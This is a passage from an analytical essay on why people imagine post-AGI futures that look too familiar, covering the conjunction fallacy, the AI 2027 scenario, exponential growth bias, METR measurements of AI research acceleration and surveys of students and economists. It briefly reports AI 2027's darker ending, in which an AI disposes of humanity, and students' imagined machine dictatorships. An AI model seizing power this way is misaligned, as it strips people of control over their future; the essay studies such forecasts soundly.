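Tetlock's experiments show that imagining many scenarios can make people's probabilities incoherent, which is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to correct a bias toward the familiar by imagining more futures. But two cases can't show whether it usually makes those probabilities less accurate. Canada did not break up, so an exercise that made a break-up seem likelier was bound to make forecasts look worse. The same exercise might have made them look better if Tetlock had run it on the Soviet Union in 1988.

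Forecasters can check that the probabilities they give to rival outcomes add up to 100%. Later training for forecasting tournaments warned against totals above 100%. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training in probability judgement improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The training covered several techniques, so the gain can't be credited to checking totals alone. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose using scenarios to broaden the range of possibilities considered and probability forecasts to judge between them.

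### Frequencies, wording and new information

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the conjunction fallacy depends on how researchers ask the question. He argued that people may reason well about how often something happens but badly about the probability of a single event. When researchers describe 100 people like Linda and ask how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, most of the errors disappear.

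Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in 1983. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in it also belongs to the first. When the researchers described a survey of 100 men and asked "how many" instead, the share making this error fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when they also asked how many of the 100 were over 55 before asking about the combination. Counting people probably makes it easier to see that one group contains the other.

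Counting helps much less when people see only one of the descriptions. Collins recounts a 1996 test in which Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda. Among students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule that the second number cannot exceed the first. But when one group estimated only the bank tellers and another only the feminist bank tellers, the second group gave higher numbers. Readers of a scenario about AGI are usually in the same position as these separate groups, because they have no shorter version to compare it with.

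Gigerenzer also argued that it makes no sense to give a probability to a single event, such as whether one particular woman is a bank teller. If he is right, no particular future after AGI has a probability, so people cannot be wrong about how probable it is. But nearly every forecast about AGI, however confident, would then be meaningless.

Some people may misread the questions, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or "an invasion and a suspension" to mean a suspension if there is an invasion. To avoid the word "probability", Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so any rolls that produce it also produce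 the shorter one. It looks more typical of the die because it has a larger share of green. Misreading may explain some errors in other problems, but it is unlikely to explain this one.

A stronger objection is that people can learn from a scenario. An analyst who hears about Poland may realise for the first time how relations could break off, and so reasonably think a suspension likelier. The analysts who heard only about the suspension may have overlooked Poland. If so, their 0.14% was too low, and the 0.47% may have been closer to the truth. Similarly, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that someone who knows the two estimates conflict still can't tell which to change. The rule requires only that, once people have thought of the invasion, they give a suspension for any reason at least as high a chance as the invasion and suspension together.

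### The case of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an unusually detailed scenario. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI agents that help to develop their own successors. By September 2027 the fourth is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it are running. The scenario has two endings. In the darker one, humanity is gone by 2035, and bioengineered human-like creatures sit in "office-like environments" all day, looking at readouts and approving of everything. (So the office outlives the human race, though the authors do give a reason: the creatures' approval satisfies some of the AI's drives.)

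In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and mentioned the Linda problem. To illustrate, he supposed that its dark ending required eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight would then be about one in 26 billion.

That figure comes almost entirely from the assumption of independence. AI that does excellent research would make better AI more likely, so the later steps should be more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If the first step had a 5% chance and each of the other seven had a 50% chance given those before it, the total would be about one in 2,560, which is ten million times higher. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his two examples is Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and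 concluded that Trump had very little chance. But a commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, another forecast that multiplies steps, points out that businesses often use the same method to estimate how many customers will complete a purchase, and that it works fairly well. Of Yudkowsky's examples, only Silver's forecast has clearly turned out wrong, which isn't enough to show that the method usually fails.

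Some of Marcus's doubts about particular steps now look wrong. He expected AI agents of the kind that appear early in the scenario to remain demonstrations "for years". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that by early February 2026 the coding agent Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Kokotajlo also estimates that events have moved roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. A story can therefore get the order of events right even if its dates are wrong, and a single probability for the whole story does not capture this.

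The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* concedes that the AI 2027 scenario leaves out events that could interrupt it. It gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. The most likely story includes none of them, because each probably won't happen. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This is one reason why 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an explosion in AI capabilities, while his median estimate was later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

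The same reasoning can make a scenario more like the present than its author expects the future to be, even when the author judges every step correctly. Suppose 20 strange things might happen after AGI, each independently and with a 10% chance. An author who includes only what is more likely than not will leave out all 20, although there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* describes only one of many possible futures, and that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a whole range. The team argues that even one scenario is useful because "painting the whole picture" helps people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and because concrete predictions let others check later who was right. At least one critic, Jan Kulveit, who also wrote *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, has bet on the outcome. He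 will pay the team $800 if *AI 2027* proves more accurate by April 2028 than an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and will receive $100 if it doesn't.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out an inconsistency that the scenario's authors had apparently missed. He objects that the dark ending gives one AI enormous new powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they are. Yet according to the scenario's own infographic, by 2029 medicine can cure cancer and even ageing, and people can upload their minds to computers. Buterin could spot this inconsistency only because the authors had specified details about the rest of the world.

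## Experiments on judging growth, and the pace of change in AI scenarios

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary index of air pollution, which stood at 3 in 1970 and rose to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. They asked them to make a quick guess at the figure for 1979. The index was growing about 2.7-fold each year, so the correct answer was roughly 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants guessed less than half of that, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

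Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. If AI keeps improving this way, the bias could lead people to imagine much slower change than will occur.

People also make this kind of mistake with their own money. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied surveys that asked Americans what $1,000 worth of furniture would cost in total if they paid in 12 monthly instalments, and what rate of interest that implied. If the total is $1,200, the annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer owes less each month, but someone who expects to pay that much may answer 20%. Households that underestimated interest more also borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. The furniture question is a rather indirect test of how people judge growth, though, because they can get it wrong just by forgetting that the debt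 shrinks.

Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff ran a more direct test in 2016. They asked a representative sample of Americans how investments would grow, and paid them for accurate answers. About a third seemed to ignore compounding altogether. In Levy and Tasoff's model, a quantity grows at a rate i for t periods, so it really multiplies by (1 + i)ᵗ, but people expect it to multiply by

(1 + θi)ᵗ + (1 − θ) · i · t.

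The number θ measures how fully a person accounts for compounding. At θ = 1 they get the right answer, and at θ = 0 they add the first period's gain every period.

If something doubles every three months, i is 1 and two years contain eight periods. Over those two years it will grow 256-fold, but someone with a θ of 0 expects it to grow ninefold.

| Time passed | Actual growth | Expected with θ = 0.5 | Expected with θ = 0 |
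|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 3.25 times | 3 times |
| 1 year | 16 times | 7 times | 5 times |
| 2 years | 256 times | 30 times | 9 times |

The three people hardly disagree for the first six months, so early experience gives the two who underestimate compounding little reason to change their minds. Someone who half accounts for compounding still gives an estimate much closer to ninefold than to 256-fold.

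### What corrects the error

Explaining exponential growth often fails to improve people's guesses about it. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that special instructions did not help. In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that showing people more data points didn't help either. A calculator can fix errors of arithmetic but not a general misunderstanding of how such growth works, a distinction Cordes, Foltice and Langer draw in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*.

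One way to help people judge growth more accurately is to invert the series so that it falls instead of rising, for instance by showing land per person instead of people per square kilometre. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) found that people made considerably smaller errors with falling series, although only about a quarter of those who saw numbers got them right.

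Another method is to give a doubling time. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked how many people would have a disease after 30 days if 974 had it at the start. They told one group that cases grew by 26% a day and another that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer was close to a million. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and the share of people who guessed too low fell from 90% to 67%.

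Graphs with a logarithmic scale also help. Equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by the same factor, so steady percentage growth looks like a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 experiment with 122 participants, people underestimated an epidemic's growth most when they saw it on an ordinary scale and the epidemic was already well advanced. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* and also found that a logarithmic scale reduced the error, as did cleaner data and better knowledge of mathematics.

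Estimating in steps is probably the most useful correction for anyone writing a scenario. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. On average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%, guessing too many cases for the first three days and too few for the last two. In the second, a three-sentence warning about this mistake reduced it. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, and then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who first estimated the number on four dates in between gave final figures 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number.

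Higher estimates aren't always more accurate, however. A number that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in 15 days, but American cases grew far more slowly in April 2020, partly because people stayed at home. Schonger and Sele note that most exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. The experiments test whether people can extend a curve, and this skill only helps with forecasting if growth stays on that curve.

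People who misjudge exponential growth also misjudge the benefit of slowing it. When Schonger and Sele asked how many cases a country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%, the correct answer was about 986,000 and the median guess was 8,600. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most people's answers were even smaller than the difference between their own estimates for fast and slow growth. People could misjudge proposals to slow down AI in the same way. If a capability doubled every six months instead of every three, it would grow 16-fold in two years instead of 256-fold. Someone who ignores compounding would expect the slowdown to reduce the increase only from ninefold to fivefold, and might reasonably see little benefit in it.

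### Human timetables in AI scenarios

Writers who understand compounding can still imagine a future that unfolds at a familiar human pace. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), an essay by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, assigns roughly one advance to each year: agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that can come up with new insights in 2026, and robots that can do physical tasks in 2027. In the 2030s, people still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman expects progress to keep accelerating, but he also expects people to keep adapting to it as they always have.

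*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, has a much more alarmed tone. It argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Its thought experiment compresses the last hundred years of discoveries into ten while human decision-making stays at its usual speed. At ten times the pace, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

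The two essays differ less about speed than their tone suggests. Altman also considers a decade of research taking place in a year, which is the same tenfold acceleration, or even in a month. They disagree about whether people could keep up. Altman thinks people can adapt to almost anything, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that governments would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another, with no time to learn from the last. Some proposed accelerations are greater than tenfold. The AI evaluation organisation METR mentions in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that some economic models have many years of progress taking place within months.

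If research moved ten times faster than it does now, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of research at today's pace. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. At the faster pace, the technology would have advanced by 33 years in that time. But a scenario in which elections and laws keep their present timetable is not necessarily biased, because constitutions fix the dates of elections and legislators need time to debate. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the 2028 presidential election takes place on time, even though the fictional AI comes to make a year's progress in about a week.

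A human timetable for the research itself is harder to defend. A writer may say that AI now does all the science, but still place a discovery in 2031, a confirmation in 2033 and a product in 2036. Those gaps come from a world where researchers apply for grants, train students and go home at night. Some of the delay might remain, because experiments take time, but the writer would need to say which part.

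### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a person about 30 seconds. The length rose to four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Task length therefore grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 in just under three years, doubling every four to five months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, close to the three months in the example above.

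These figures become less certain as tasks get longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) points out that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 looked much too conservative by March. The forecast allowed for compounding, so the mistake was in the rate of growth. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

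Growth with a constant doubling time is already exponential, but the doubling time may be getting shorter because AI helps to build better AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators who had spent 11 weeks looking at the company's internal data estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

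The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The case is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and because companies don't release all their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, but that Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

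Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls that extrapolation naive, and the trend behind it has lasted only about a year. But anyone who dismisses it because it sounds absurd is relying on the same intuition that led people to misjudge the pollution index.

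Other studies measure how much AI contributes to particular research tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast on this one task.

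*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can choose good experiments. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The human attempts came from 24 experts in all. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

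When Sherburn measured the models by their final scores, however, progress did not accelerate, and performance kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both results can be right, because even a small improvement late in a project may take human researchers a great deal of computing, so a model that scores slightly better can save a lot of it. How fast AI appears to be improving therefore depends on what is measured, and a forecaster who expects modest progress may simply have chosen to measure final scores.

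### AI models that date advances too late

AI models seem to underestimate how fast science moves. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues asked six models to date scientific advances that had happened after the models' training data ended. All six tended to guess too late, with median errors ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted a finding about opioid painkillers for November 2029, but researchers had published it by December 2025.

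The design accounts for at least some of this. Wu and colleagues included only advances that had happened by March 2026, which left out any that the models expected by then but that didn't happen. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so it could place an advance at most seven months too early, but many years too late. An unbiased but very uncertain forecaster would also look late on such a test.

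One of their questions avoids this problem because nobody knew the answer when they asked it. In April 2026 the best score on a test of how well AI agents operate a computer was 79.6%, and the six models tested had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. But that is only one question, and newer models have since overtaken all six.

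The researchers also compared how accurately people and GPT-4o dated 100 advances in AI, given the same background information. The people scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54, where 1 would mean the right month every time. However, the people answered after the advances had happened, and although they had to skip any they recognised, some may have remembered more than they realised. Nobody has shown that the models learned their caution from human writing, but anyone who asks a model to help write a scenario may still get dates that are too late.

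### The case for slower effects

Even if AI improves as fast as METR estimates, the rest of society may change more slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as something like a separate species. Inventing a method, turning it into products and reorganising work around those products are separate processes, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around electric power.

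Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable, though some readers have taken the word to imply that the view depends on AI being unimpressive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI does.

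In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and because drugs can hurt people. A trial that has to show that patients are still alive after five years takes at least five years. Builders also have to wait for permits, for materials and for concrete to set, and appeals can prolong court cases.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with two for research and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the drug still takes just over eight years, so the whole process is only about 1.25 times as fast. The same reasoning applies to AI research. If coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding can only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR argues, in a personal capacity, that much faster coding need not mean much faster research, though others at METR disagree.

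Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the measured acceleration extends to all kinds of work. They see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can easily check the answer and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but also cautions that it may not apply to tasks whose results are harder to check. TasteVal counts somewhat against this doubt because its problems were open-ended, although they still had scores.

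The weak point of the bottleneck argument is that a slow step need not limit output. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that only half failed, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long. Researchers could also run more trials at once. Kapoor and colleagues accept that bottlenecks can change. They criticise people who name a bottleneck without examining it further, and want to know whether testing on computers or better regulation could make trials faster.

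### Telling a misread curve from a bottleneck

Two people may both expect hospitals in 2040 to look much as they do now, but for different reasons. One thinks AI will be nine times as capable in two years, because that is how the last few months felt. The other calculates that it will be 256 times as capable, but expects clinical trials to slow change anyway. Only the first has underestimated exponential growth. That person would probably make the same mistake about a savings account, where there are no trials or regulators, and might give a different answer after working through the two years one quarter at a time. Redoing the calculation wouldn't change the second person's forecast. To refute it, a critic would have to show that trials could be much shorter or that they matter less than they seem to.

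Nobody seems to have given Levy and Tasoff's questions to the people who write AI scenarios, so it is unclear how many of them underestimate exponential growth. Some may well have guessed too low and then found a bottleneck to justify the guess. The opposite mistake is to treat a 256-fold increase in the length of tasks that AI can do as a 256-fold change in society.

People can also assume, without checking, that a bottleneck will last as long in the future as it does today. Before 2020, the fastest vaccine to be developed, for mumps, took about four years. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine went from its first human trial to public use in under a year, because companies ran stages in parallel that they would normally run in sequence, and regulators reviewed results as they came in. But the trials still needed tens of thousands of volunteers, and researchers still had to wait months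 to see which of them fell ill.

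## Interviews and surveys about life with advanced AI

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, about society over the next 50 to 100 years. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025, after ChatGPT came out. None of the students worked in IT or studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The interviewers distinguished what the students could imagine from what they expected.

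The good futures that students imagined often differed little from the present in technology or social organisation, and the main change was usually less housework. One student pictured everything working like a robot vacuum cleaner, in a house that obeyed spoken commands. Another wanted robots to wash the dishes, cook and clean. Some students hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but they tended to say so briefly and in general terms. A few described good futures in detail.

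The bad futures were much more dramatic. Students described a civil war between humans and robots, a dictatorship of machines, and people with nothing left to do. Many thought first of the film *Terminator*. About a third used a science fiction title as shorthand, and one simply answered "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, yet 50 brought it up unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. One student had never seen *Terminator* but felt influenced by it.

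These bad futures are further from the present, but they aren't much more original, because they are still wars and dictatorships, with robots as the enemy or machines as the rulers. The students in Budapest started from the first example that came to mind, a film, just as Ward's students started from a dog or a cat.

### Why good futures were harder to imagine

More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Vicsek and Pinter attribute this to a shortage of stories, and call the result an "AI futures imagination gap". Films provide plots, characters and turning points for a disaster, but the students could name only three with anything positive to borrow: *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*. (In *Elysium*, the rich live on a comfortable space station and everyone else stays on a ruined Earth.)

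The interviews fit this explanation, but they fit others too. A 20-year-old who likes her life may want the same life with less cleaning. The smart home she imagines would then reflect her preferences and show very little about her imagination. It may also be harder to describe a society that works than one that has collapsed, however many films people have seen. Researchers could test the explanation by giving some people detailed stories of good futures before the interview, but Vicsek and Pinter didn't do this.

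The students expected milder futures than the worst they could imagine. Most thought that science fiction exaggerates real problems. Only six called it entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. They generally put the extreme bad futures 100 to 200 years away and thought them unlikely, but considered household robots achievable. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles the plot of a film. If so, someone can vividly imagine machines taking over and still expect a familiar future, because they associate the takeover with *Terminator*.

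The students' own use of AI changed what they drew on. In the first round, several had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, and films were often their main source. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. The belief that machines could not be truly creative had largely disappeared. Students who extrapolated from the tools they knew often imagined a future close to the present, while others took ChatGPT as a sign that the films might be partly right. Because each round involved different students, the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind.

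Sixty non-technical students in one city do not represent Hungarians or people in general. Vicsek and Pinter add that young people have probably seen more dystopian stories than older people have. A more serious limit for the question of bias is that the interviewers asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" but did not ask students to suppose that AI could do all cognitive work. Imagining a smart home in 2080 therefore did not contradict anything the students had been asked to assume.

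Interviewers gave another group of 30 Hungarian students a premise, an imagined 2060 in which technology had put many people out of work, and asked them about a universal basic income. The students dismissed the scenario, said they were optimistic about jobs, and preferred creating work to paying people without it. They thought that people who didn't work would become useless members of society, a view that echoed the Hungarian government's talk of a "work-based society". This comes closer to ignoring a premise, although the students may simply have been saying that they found the scenario implausible.

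### What people expect to change in society

People expect some things to change. In 2009 the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues described a "folk theory of social change", an everyday belief that societies naturally develop from traditional communities into modern ones. In this view, technology and the economy advance, and people become more competent but less warm and less moral. Someone who holds this belief expects human character to change along with technology, but in the same direction they think it has been changing for generations.

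In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) asked 595 people across eight studies to imagine society in 2050 after one particular change, such as legal marijuana or success in limiting climate change. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in matters such as crime, inequality and technology, and in people's character and values. Only ratings of how warm and moral people would be were consistently related to participants' support for the change. It is hard to say which came first, because people who already favour legal marijuana, for example, may be more inclined to think it would make others warmer and more moral.

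None of this research was about AI, and ratings of this kind leave little room for an unfamiliar answer. Participants could say that 2050 would have more or less crime, or that people would be warmer or colder, but not that crime or personal warmth would no longer mean much.

### What experts predict if AI surpasses people

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave economists a much stronger premise to work from. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average, so haste is unlikely to explain the answers.

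Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI can surpass "the best human minds and workers" and finish years of research in months or even days. No freelance programmer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it. AI agents can run a publishing company and a film studio as well as highly competent chief executives, and robots can do the full range of work in advanced factories. All this costs no more than a human professional's salary. The description is close to AGI with very good robots. On average, the economists gave it a 14% chance.

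Respondents forecast "the annualized change, in percent" in the real gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States between the beginning of 2045 and the beginning of 2050. They also forecast the labour force participation rate in 2050, which is roughly the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. For each measure, they gave an overall forecast and then one that assumed the rapid scenario. The medians were as follows.

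| Forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

At the start of 2025, economic growth was averaging 2.4% a year and labour force participation was 62.6%. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected unemployment of 6% in 2050. Combined with their participation forecast, this implies that about 52% of adults would have jobs, compared with about 60% in early 2025. They expected the labour share, the fraction of income paid for human work, to fall from about 55% to 45%.

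Their forecasts for types of work are harder to reconcile with the scenario. Business and analytical jobs made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025, and the economists expected about the same share in 2050 even with rapid progress, although much of the work that AI does best in the scenario is office work. They expected skilled trade and industrial jobs to fall sharply, from about 13% to 8%. The superforecasters thought that generative AI would assist with only 33% of working hours in 2050, two decades after it became able to outperform the best human workers at no greater cost.

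### Whether the answers fit the premise

Karger and colleagues also asked about 2030, but those answers are a poor test. The growth question covered the five years up to the beginning of 2030, while the scenario describes AI at the end of that year. An economist could accept the whole scenario and still predict ordinary growth, because nearly all of the period comes before the AI it describes. The same problem affects the economists' ranking of occupations by expected job growth up to 2030, which hardly changed when they assumed rapid progress.

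That doesn't excuse the forecasts for 2050. The economists' most common explanation was that technologies take decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. They had read in the instructions that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. A forecast of 3.5% is therefore consistent with the scenario, but it requires the obstacles to hold for about 20 years against cheap AI that could presumably help to remove some of them. In some formal models of an economy after AGI, productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

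According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, some of the economists also doubt that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. This is a weaker reason, since no past economy had machines like these. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on past figures, which the survey displayed prominently in charts beside the questions. Hiding the charts from a random half of the respondents would show how much difference they made.

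Some respondents also seem to have changed the scenario's premise. Karger and colleagues report that those who did most often assumed faster progress in AI and slower progress in robotics. Those assumptions may well be more realistic, but they make the forecasts less informative about the world the scenario describes.

Karger and colleagues found that economists' different views about what a given level of AI would do accounted for 19% of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2050, while different views about which level would arrive accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This conflicts with the economist Tom Cunningham, who has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If the finding is right, many economists would go on forecasting a familiar economy even if they became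 convinced that very powerful AI was coming. The finding is less secure if people who read the same scenario imagined different AI systems.

A group's median forecast can resemble the recent past even when many of its members expect upheaval. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts predicted growth of at least 10% a year by 2050. The median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that participation would fall below about 45%. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and a quarter of its computer scientists expected participation of 30% or less.

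Experts predict larger changes from the present in some areas than in others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that members of the same panel associated rapid progress with a ten-year rise in life expectancy and a doubling of growth in advanced economies. American life expectancy took about 60 years to rise by nine years. Yet many doubted that people would be more satisfied with their lives. The survey by Karger and colleagues defined satisfaction as where people would place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best. Someone whose life had improved greatly might stay on the same rung because their idea of the best possible life had improved too.

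### Answers that respondents could not give

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of the respondents who forecast the highest growth doubted that the questions would still make sense, because American GDP might not include an economy that had expanded into space, or the United States might no longer exist. Respondents who thought the growth question would become invalid, for example because human economic activity had ended, were instructed to enter −100%, so someone who expected enormous wealth that GDP could not measure would have had to give the same answer as someone who expected total collapse.

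Researchers have a good reason to ask about GDP and jobs, because they can later check the forecasts against official statistics. But these questions require respondents to describe the future in terms of a country, an economy and a labour force. When told to suppose that AI could surpass the best human workers, most respondents in the survey still forecast growth and employment not far outside the range of the past century, though the survey can't show that these forecasts are wrong.

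The overall forecasts for 2030 will be easy to check, but those that assume rapid progress can be checked only if it happens, and the economists thought it probably wouldn't. They may have become less sure of that. The median economist in the February panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but predicted much the same growth if it happened. Both surveys closed months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

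## Studies of Silicon Valley and Western assumptions in visions of AI

Karger and colleagues' survey asked explicitly about American GDP. When a chief executive writes about what AI will do for "humanity", it is less clear whose country, economy and tastes the author has in mind. Some researchers try to find out by looking at what such essays leave out.

Many of these studies use the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009 in a comparison of the United States and South Korea. American officials had presented nuclear power as a dangerous force that a responsible government could contain, and South Korean officials had presented it as a way to develop the nation. *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, explains that the concept at first concerned nations. In 2015 Jasanoff widened it to "collectively held,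 institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can help bring about. A blogger's daydream may become an imaginary if the heads of large companies repeat it in public and governments start to act on it.

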